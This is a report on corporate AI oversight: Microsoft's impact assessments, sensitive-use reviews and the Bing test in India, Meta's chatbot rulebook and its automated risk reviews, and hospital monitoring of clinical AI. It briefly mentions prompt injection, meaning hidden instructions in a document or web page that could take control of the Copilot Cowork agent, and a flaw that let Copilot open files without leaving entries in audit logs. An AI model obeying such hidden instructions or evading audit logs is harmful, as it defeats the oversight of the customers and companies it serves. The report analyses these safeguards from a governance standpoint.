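The first goal in the 2022 Standard, under the principle of accountability, calls on teams to assess all AI systems using Impact Assessments. Under Requirement A1.1, a team must complete the assessment early in development, typically while it is still defining the product's purpose, and record it in a template from the Office of Responsible AI. Under Requirement A1.2, the team must review the completed assessment with people designated by its own part of the company. The team must also update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage.

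Under these rules, the energy supplier's team would have had to reopen the assessment in April, because granting refunds was a new intended use. If the team had changed only the underlying model, the reassessment might have waited until the annual update, unless the change came with a new release stage.

Suppose a Microsoft team wanted to sell software that rates job applicants' enthusiasm from video interviews. Microsoft asks the team, in its template, to assess how the system would solve the problem posed by each intended use. The team would have to argue that facial expressions in a recorded interview indicate enthusiasm, and perhaps that enthusiasm predicts good work. The proposal might well fail this test of fitness for purpose.

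Next the team lists the system's stakeholders, with the potential benefits and harms for each. Recruiters would save time, but applicants with facial paralysis, or from cultures where people smile less at strangers, might lose a job because of a low score. Microsoft's guide to the form covers fairness, the readiness of the technology, the complexity of the task and the setting, and the role people play in the system's operation. It then covers adverse impacts, beginning with restricted uses.

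The completed form shows reviewers the team's reasoning while the design can still change. It is weaker evidence of how the product will behave, which later tests have to establish. The team is also describing its own product, so if nobody on the team thinks of applicants with facial paralysis, the form will omit them, and a reviewer who reads only the form may not notice.

### How a sensitive use reaches the Office

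The interview software would also need a central review. Microsoft requires one if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could have any of three effects:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that warns factory workers of danger;
- a restriction of human rights, as when cameras with image recognition discourage people from assembling in public.

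This trigger also covers misuse, so a team cannot avoid a review by writing a harmless purpose on the form if it can foresee that customers will use the product for something else. But the trigger still depends on what the team foresees.

Microsoft teams must notify the Office of any sensitive use and then take additional governance steps, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD. The Office also keeps a separate list of restricted uses, which it revises periodically. The third category, unsupported uses, covers foreseeable customer uses that a system was not designed or tested for. Microsoft advises customers against these.

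Once a case arrives, reviewers work out which risks matter for that product. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account, qualified for review because it can act by itself. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, and together they identified several risks, including instructions hidden in a document or web page that could take control of the agent. The product team tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Before a product's release, assessment teams check that the product team has dealt with the risks on its list.

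A product referred as a sensitive use may go ahead under the ordinary requirements, with extra safeguards, for fewer purposes, or to a limited group of customers at first. Microsoft can also refuse to build it. The Deployer Chapter is strictest about other companies' software, since a deployment in a restricted category cannot proceed. For other deployments, teams write down the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

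It is less clear who prevails if the Office objects and a product team wants to launch anyway. Microsoft calls the programme "oversight" but also describes what the reviewers provide as guidance. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls it "hands-on counseling", a term that does not usually imply the power to forbid anything. The Standard's requirements are company policy, so a reviewer who can point to one has a strong position. A reviewer with a new concern that no rule covers may only be able to persuade the team or take the matter to more senior people.

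### Case numbers and narrowed products

The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them came between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice the average of roughly 240 a year over the previous six years or so. In the same twelve months, Microsoft also conducted almost 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. At that rate most of the reviews must be fairly routine, and the automatic sorting has to pick out the few that need more time.

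More than 30% of the recent sensitive-use cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences. Healthcare was already a growth area in 2024. Custom work matters for a mandate's scope because a company can review its standard products carefully and then sell a riskier version to one large customer. Google Cloud set up a separate committee for custom projects, while Microsoft reviews them through its usual sensitive-use process.

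Microsoft does not break these cases down by outcome, so it is unclear how many products the reviewers stopped. In 2023 it claimed it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In 2019, Brad Smith described one refusal. A California law enforcement agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and on their body cameras, and Microsoft turned it down because the software would have led officers to question too many innocent women and people from minorities.

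The 2026 report's detailed examples are products that Microsoft released with limits. Copilot Cowork refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It needs approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to customers in an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

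Copilot Health, which combines users' questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices, also went through a sensitive-use review. The reviewers and the product team worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and members of the public and more than 250 clinicians took part in human evaluations. In May 2026 Microsoft released the product to selected adults in the United States, a group similar to the people the company had consulted.

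Both accounts suggest that reviews change products, but Microsoft, like Google, chose which cases to describe. It also wrote both accounts after the products had launched, when it could credit the review process with the safeguards, some of which the product teams might have added anyway. Counts of refusals, conditional approvals and overruled objections would be much better evidence, and Microsoft could publish them without naming any customers.

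### Problems after release

A different part of Microsoft, the Microsoft Security Response Center, handles most reports of trouble once a product is in use. The center, which deals with flaws in all the company's software, received more than 11,000 AI-related submissions in 2025 and opened over 600 full AI safety or security cases. It classified 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm produced by AI. Microsoft has written procedures for 13 kinds of incident, so staff do not have to decide who should do what during one.

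Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in customers' audit logs. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records in another system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and repaired the logging. A pre-launch reviewer could easily have missed the flaw because it lay in the connection between Copilot and an older product.

Microsoft uses such incidents to update its safeguards and rules, but it doesn't specify which ones would send a product back to the Sensitive Uses team for a new review. The security centre is well suited to flaws that engineers can repair. But if Copilot Health turned out to give harmful advice to anxious people, the better question might be whether Microsoft should offer it to them at all, which is closer to the question the Office of Responsible AI originally decided.

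### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, put OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Microsoft's own rules could not fully cover models that another company was developing, so the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them, and had used these processes for several models, including GPT-4.

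When a model crossed one of a set of capability thresholds, the board would review it before its "first release or downstream deployment", the latter meaning its use in somebody's product. The review included capability discovery, an attempt to find out what the model could do. The trigger is partly circular, because somebody has to know a good deal about a model's abilities to tell whether it has crossed a threshold, and the review is supposed to supply some of that knowledge.

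### The test in India

Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days it had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and that the lessons had helped it prepare the new Bing.

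In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made a more serious claim. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

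Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this and told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Shaw later acknowledged that Bing had mixed answers from an early version of GPT-4 into small tests in India, and that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

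OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the company's safety record in general terms, but her quoted statement did not address India. OpenAI apparently had its own concerns about Bing and had warned Microsoft that the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

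Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a later Wall Street Journal report that an independent director of OpenAI learned of the unapproved test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. If that is right, the breach stayed hidden from the people who could have demanded an explanation from Altman.

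Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the Bing test was his only specific complaint in the article. Shaw's later admission and the Wall Street Journal's account make the central claim much stronger, but the claim that the board knew about the strange behaviour and let the wider release go ahead still depends largely on Kokotajlo's account.

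### Was a small test a deployment?

Microsoft could argue that it had not yet released anything. Companies often show a new feature to a small share of users, compare the results with the old version, and withdraw it if it performs badly. These tests partly serve to find risks that staff cannot find by themselves. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." If the board had to approve every experiment, it might never see evidence from real users before deciding.

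The argument that the board should have reviewed the test is stronger. The people in India were using a search engine, and a strange or hostile answer would affect them the same way whether Microsoft called the product a test or a launch. A small test limits how many people a model can harm, but it does little to protect each person who encounters it. The board was also meant to examine a model's capabilities before anyone outside the company depended on it. By the time the board learned of the test from users' complaints, members of the public had already done some of that examination.

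The wording that Microsoft published in 2023 seems to cover the test, since an unreleased model inside Bing is a downstream deployment in the ordinary sense. The companies may have used different wording in 2022. Either way, a manager at Bing could have honestly believed that "deployment" happened on launch day. The rule needed to refer to an event that left no room for interpretation, such as the first time anyone outside the two companies receives output from an unreleased model.

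A rule that strict would also need a faster route for small tests, provided Microsoft limited the number of users, monitored the conversations and stopped if certain problems appeared. The companies would have to name the person who must report, because Microsoft controlled what users saw but OpenAI supplied the model, and each could have assumed that the other had asked for approval. OpenAI could have required that approval before handing over the model for any public use.

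A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Windows Central, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers did not think this model needed to go to the joint board. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted him. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness, asked to assume that Molo could prove this, testified that a board of directors cannot accept such conduct.

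Whatever Altman said, the disagreement was possible because the rule did not specify how much a new version must differ to need its own review. The companies had not clearly defined a release in the India case or a model in the GPT-4 Turbo case. A list would also have helped with GPT-4 Turbo. The board could have required a review whenever OpenAI trained a model further or gave it new tools, with the expedited route for minor changes.

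### Whether the joint board still exists

It is unclear whether the board is still active. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023, and the June 2024 New York Times article treated it as one of the safety procedures Kokotajlo had seen at OpenAI. The companies do not seem to have publicly announced that they closed it.

Microsoft's later accounts give more attention to its own reviewers. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on deployment safety for generative AI, and according to the company's summary of that report, Microsoft's own pre-deployment process reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. The sections on governance and release in the 2026 report do not mention the joint board. Microsoft now also trains its own general-purpose models, and OpenAI has separate committees for its releases. The board may have closed without an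 announcement, or it may continue with a smaller role. If it has closed, a test like the one in India would presumably go through Microsoft's ordinary pre-release review, and OpenAI would have no vote on it.

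## Meta: who approves the rules, and how far review can be automated

A company whose reviewers work from written rules, as Microsoft's do, has to decide who approves those rules. At Meta, several departments approved an internal rulebook that let the company's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. In 2025, Meta also planned to automate most of its staff's risk reviews of new features.

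### The chatbot content standards

Reuters disclosed Meta's rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in August 2025. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on its platforms. According to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation and praise the child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

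Other passages let chatbots write false claims about real people if they labelled the claims as untrue, and made an exception to the ban on hate speech for statements that demean people because of their race. The standards marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate. According to the document, they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters sent its questions, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called those passages erroneous and said they contradicted the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages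 that Reuters asked about and declined to share the new version.

Outsiders could not check what had replaced the withdrawn text. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called such rulebooks some of the best documentation of the models' expected behaviour and wanted AI companies to be more open about them. Publishing a rule against romantic conversations with children would hardly help anyone get round it, although publishing the whole document could help people get round other limits. Parents could also have objected to the withdrawn text if Meta had published it.

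### Why several signatures did not stop the rule

Reuters reported which departments approved the standards, but not what each was supposed to check. In a typical company, a lawyer looks for breaches of the law, a policy specialist looks for trouble with governments, and an engineer checks whether contractors can apply the rules consistently. All three could approve a 200-page document in good faith, each assuming that someone else had considered child safety. They could also approve it without reading every example.

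Meta's experience with users' posts may have made the mistake easier. A social media company spends much of its time deciding which posts are bad enough to remove, and it tolerates many that it would never write itself. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. If the people who wrote the chatbot standards applied the test they used for posts, they were considering what Meta could tolerate rather than what its own product should tell a child.

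Stone's explanation implies that the passages were a mistake. The separate limit for children under 13 makes this harder to believe, because somebody must have considered how the rule should vary with age. The approvers may have noticed the passages and accepted them.

Documents from a lawsuit brought by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, show that some employees did object to related decisions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents made public in January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that it was "not advisable or defensible" to create or market romantic AI characters representing minors for adults. Antigone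 Davis, global head of safety, supported blocking adults from creating them, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, but a colleague's summary from February 2024 describes him as wanting fewer restrictions on the companions than safety staff did. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee recalled pushing hard to let parents turn the chatbots off and meeting resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group. Meta replied that the documents gave a "flawed and inaccurate picture", according to Gairola (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens*. New Mexico was suing Meta and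 had reason to quote the most damaging messages. The messages concern access to companions and the characters adults could create, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta approved its content standards.

They do suggest that Meta employed people who were willing to speak for young users but who could not prevail over the executives responsible for the product. Of the people who approved the standards, the chief ethicist perhaps came closest to representing users. But an ethicist who signs alongside the lawyers and engineers, and has no separate task, can easily come to share their view of what is reasonable.

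A mandate could require one named person, such as the head of child safety, to read every rule that affects minors and approve or reject each one separately. Executives who overruled that person would have to give the directors written reasons. If the passages were a slip, a specialist reading them one at a time would probably have caught them, and if the approvers had accepted them knowingly, the directors would have learned of the disagreement.

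Meta also needed a trigger for reopening the rules. Before Reuters obtained the document, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers and took part in sexual role play with them. Edward Markey, a US senator, had written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots as early as September 2023. His office's later *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* complained that Meta left the standards alone until Reuters made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions, but either way the pressure came from a news agency. If Meta had required someone to reread the relevant rules after any credible report of sexual conversations with minors, it could have found the passages itself.

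### What courts and states have required since

In New Mexico's case, a jury heard the consumer protection claims between 2 February and 24 March 2026, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that in August Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safety measures, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Torrez describes these restrictions as a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors. The case covered much more than chatbots, so the payments are not a penalty for the content standards alone.

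A court has thus imposed a rule that Meta's approvers could have written themselves, but it covers only children in New Mexico. Education Week (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and planned to appeal.

Later that month Meta reached a settlement worth up to about $17 billion with 52 attorneys general from other states and territories, who had accused it of harming children through the design of Facebook and Instagram. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Torrez had hoped the settlement would match New Mexico's chatbot ban, but it did not, he told Gioino (2026) in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. He was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots.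 Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media, according to Whitford and Miller (2026) in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

The settlement also creates an outside auditor, who will check Meta's compliance for five years. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor can examine staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns straight to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The auditor has better access to information than most oversight boards but a narrower scope, which is set by the terms of the settlement. A chatbot flirting with a teenager would presumably fall outside that scope unless it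 also broke those terms.

### From human reviewers to a questionnaire

Meta's product reviews grew partly out of a 2012 agreement between the company, then called Facebook, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its handling of personal information. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that, according to current and former employees, this agreement was why the company had to review products for privacy. Reviewers also considered whether a new feature could harm minors or spread misleading and toxic content, which Meta called integrity review. Because the agreement concerned personal information, Meta may have had more freedom to change its integrity reviews than its privacy reviews.

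Until 2025, people did almost all of this work, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. Allyn and Bond, two NPR reporters, obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them and launches.

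People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those on which a team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and according to the documents the product team decides whether to request it. This moved Meta closer to the reviews on request that Google began with in 2018.

A questionnaire is also a poor way to detect new kinds of risk, because its writers can only ask about dangers they already know. If the form covers data collection and violent content but not emotional attachment, a team that has built an affectionate chatbot could answer every question truthfully and receive instant approval. Microsoft's factual questions would have the same limitation.

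The change did not apply everywhere. Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, so European users may have kept more of the old protection. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly.

### The dispute over automation

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It said that it audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the aim was to simplify decision-making and give product teams more responsibility. Meta said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments* that it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme.

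Meta argued most clearly that automation frees up experts when it discussed moderating users' posts. It said AI screening let its reviewers concentrate on the content most likely to break its rules. The same reasoning applies to product reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work. She also thought companies need more automation to move both quickly and well, but that people should check the systems.

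The documents show Meta considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, which fits poorly with its description of the automated decisions as low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, who asked not to be named, expected faster launches with less scrutiny to increase risks.

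Some of these critics had worked on the reviews that Meta was automating, and might overrate those reviews. Krieger had left before the new system existed. But his point about incentives doesn't depend on how good the AI is. If the people who fill in the questionnaire want a quick approval, even an excellent system will work from answers that make a project look safe.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company makes 10,000 product changes a year and 2% of them, or 200, are risky enough to need human review. An automated sorter reads the questionnaires and sends 1,000 changes to human reviewers. It misses one risky change in ten.

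| | Sent to a person | Cleared automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 820 | 8,980 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

No person reviews 9,000 of the changes, and 20 of those are risky. The company could truthfully report that 99.8% of its automatic approvals were correct, but a sorter that approved every change without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The directors should instead ask what share of the risky changes the sorter misses, which here is 10%.

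Human reviewers also miss things. Suppose that reading all 10,000 changes left them so rushed that they overlooked 15% of the risky ones, or 30 a year. With only 1,000 to read, they might overlook just 5% of the 180 risky changes that reach them, which is 9. Adding the 20 that the sorter misses gives 29, almost the same as before, and most teams get their answer at once. This is the strongest form of Meta's argument, but it holds only if the company keeps its reviewers and lets them spend the extra time on hard cases. If it cut staff until the remaining reviewers were as rushed as before, they would overlook 27 of the 180, and the total would rise to 47.

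### What the mandate must require

The obvious safeguard is to have people check a sample of the automatic approvals, as Meta says it does. Allyn and Bond's report doesn't give the sample's size. In the example, a random 10% sample would add 900 reviews a year and uncover two of the 20 risky changes on average. There is about a 12% chance that it would uncover none, and a manager might then conclude that the sorter made no mistakes.

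Random sampling is therefore a weak way to catch individual mistakes. Suppose that 900 of the 9,000 automatic approvals involve minors or chatbots, and that 12 of the 20 missed risks are among them. If the company used its 900 reviews on that group instead, it could find all 12, provided the reviewers recognised them. It could also do these reviews before launch, and so find the risks before users encounter them. A mandate should list subjects that a person must always review, whatever the questionnaire's result and whether or not the product team wants a review.

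The company would still need some random checks, because its list might leave out the subject that causes the next problem. It could also test the sorter on the questionnaires from 100 past changes that turned out to be risky. The sorter in the example would wrongly clear about ten. Estimating the miss rate this way takes much less work than a random sample, but it only covers risks the company already understands.

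The mandate could put these requirements in a few sentences:

> Before launch, a person must review every change that affects minors or a chatbot. Each month, internal audit randomly selects 10% of all other automatic approvals, and reviewers from outside the product team reassess them without seeing the sorter's decision. The company retests the sorter on past cases every quarter and whenever it changes the sorter or the questionnaire. The oversight board receives the results and may suspend automatic approval for any type of product.

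Internal audit chooses the sample because a product team might offer its safest work. The reviewers do not see the sorter's decision because they might otherwise defer to it. The test is quarterly because product teams gradually learn which answers bring an instant approval, so a sorter that worked well in January may miss more by December even if nobody has altered it.

The mandate also has to specify what happens after a reviewer finds a mistake. Somebody must have the power to withdraw or restrict the product immediately. The company should then search for other changes with similar questionnaire answers, because the same gap has probably let some of them through. It also needs to track how small changes accumulate. A team could add memory to a chatbot in March, a more affectionate tone in May and access for teenagers in July, and each step might look minor on its own form. A rule that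 requires human review of a product after a fixed number of automatic approvals, or after a year, would let someone consider the changes together.

None of these checks would have caught the flaws in Meta's content standards if the reviewers had assumed the standards were correct. A chatbot that flirted with a 15-year-old could have complied with the standards, so the sorter would have cleared it and a reviewer applying the same standards would have agreed. Reviewers therefore need the right to report that a decision followed the rules but was still wrong, and whoever controls the rules must be required to reply.

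## Hospitals and banks: reviewing systems that change after launch

At Meta, a review normally begins because a product team has changed something. Hospitals and banks have long had to deal with models that become unreliable even when nobody has changed them. A model that predicted well when a hospital or bank approved it can predict badly a few months later because patients arrive with a new disease or borrowers lose their jobs in a recession.

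### Why approval at launch expires

An oversight board approves a system based on evidence about one version, used by certain people on certain data, and all three can change after launch. Medical researchers often use the term "dataset shift" for a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in practice. In a letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) divided the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour.

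Some technical causes are easy to overlook. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly after a switch to different data management software, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. When American hospitals adopted a new set of diagnostic codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least a fifth more or less common, although the patients were the same. A vendor's routine update can have a similar effect if it redefines a variable that a model uses, and the hospital may not notice until the predictions look odd.

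Medical practice changes too, and models that estimate heart disease risk became less accurate as more people took statins. Users also adapt to a system. Early studies suggested that software for reading mammograms helped radiologists, but some later ones found that those who used it detected fewer cancers, perhaps because they had come to rely on it. A short trial before launch would probably miss this, since people need time to become complacent.

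A system can also change the data its owners later use to judge it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that a new algorithm may change medical practice, so that new data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records now show ten cases of sepsis among 100 alerts, so the alert appears to have been wrong 90% of the time, when the true figure was 60%. If the vendor retrained the model on these records, the model might learn that such patients are safe. Banks have a related problem with credit models, because they never find out whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid their loans.

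### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Many U.S. hospitals use a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set its alert to go off at a score of 6, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. With a threshold that low, many alerts will be false even if the scores are accurate. Of every 100 patients who score exactly 6, about 94 should not develop sepsis in that time.

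The hospital had set up a Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018 to oversee AI in patient care, according to the University of Michigan Medical School's *A crash course in AI*. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The committee switched off the sepsis model. Finlayson and colleagues, including Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee at the time, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many of the new patients had a fever caused by a virus.

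In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Over the same period the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so part of the rise came from the absence of healthier patients. But the total number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day (43%).

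The researchers did not test whether the alerts were correct. The model may have mistaken Covid-19 for sepsis, as the letter suggests, or it may have correctly identified a group of very sick patients. The committee didn't have to settle this before acting. Nurses in a crowded hospital can respond to only so many alerts, and even an accurate alert might have led to the wrong treatment, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

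The committee could act on the nurses' complaint within weeks. If its mandate had required proof that the model had become less accurate, the alerts would have continued through the first wave of the pandemic while somebody collected the data.

Michigan Medicine's current *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* explains how the committee approves a tool, but its list of responsibilities does not include monitoring endorsed tools or withdrawing them. A new model may have to run in the background for six months before the committee decides whether clinicians should use it. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine voting departments represented. Another hospital policy may cover monitoring and withdrawal, and the events of 2020 show that the committee could act when it had to. But a nurse who read only the charter would not know who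 must respond to the next complaint. Extending the unanimity rule to withdrawals would be unwise, because a single member could then keep a faulty tool running.

After the alert was switched off, it was still unclear how well the model worked in ordinary times. Michigan researchers tested it using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. Its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A board that monitors such a tool therefore needs to know whether each prediction came before or after doctors suspected sepsis.

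### Duke's checkpoints and the national surveys

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, reviews its clinical algorithms in four phases under a programme called ABCDS Oversight. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes the first two. During model development, the team tests the algorithm on past records. In silent evaluation, the algorithm runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. In the third phase, clinicians use the algorithm while Duke evaluates its effect on care. If the results are good, Duke deploys it generally in the fourth. Duke can stop the project at checkpoints between phases. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the programme covered 52 models when Duke's researchers published their account of it.

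Silent evaluation partly solves the problem of a system that changes its own data. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the hospital can compare them with what happens under ordinary care. That comparison is no longer possible once clinicians see the alerts, so the hospital should keep the silent-phase results as a baseline. The final phase is harder to design because it has no natural end. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review without a specified method for detecting drift. The paper promotes an automated alternative, but a board that meets at intervals still needs a way to learn about sudden changes between meetings.

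Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after launch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey from 2024, when 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records. Among those that used it, 79% reported evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% did this for all or most of their models. A further 18% did not know whether they did any, which leaves about 3% that said they did none.

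The question combined evaluation and monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model once could give the same answer as one that checks every week. Hospitals also reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of the invited hospitals did not respond. The 79% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of continuous monitoring. An "I don't know" from the person who knows most about a hospital's information technology is also worrying, because it suggests that any monitoring happens without central oversight.

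In the same survey, about three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department heads and 55% named a senior executive. Chang and colleagues compare this shared accountability to the layers of control in a bank, where business units, risk managers and internal auditors each have a separate task. The comparison overstates the similarity unless the hospitals have also divided the work.

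### Seventeen practitioners and eight review boards

Surveys of this kind do not show how a review board works from day to day. Hadley and colleagues tried to find out by interviewing technical staff, mainly people who build, use or evaluate algorithms. They contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. Three worked in finance, four in health, five in technology and five in other fields. Eight said their organisation had what the researchers call an algorithm review board, though each organisation used its own name for it.

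| Sector | Boards | What they review | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | Every algorithm, more closely if the risk is high | Both |
| Health | 4 | Everything (two boards), documentation (one), cases on request (one) | Three of four |
| Government | 1 | Cases selected by risk | No |
| Technology | 1 | Documentation | No |

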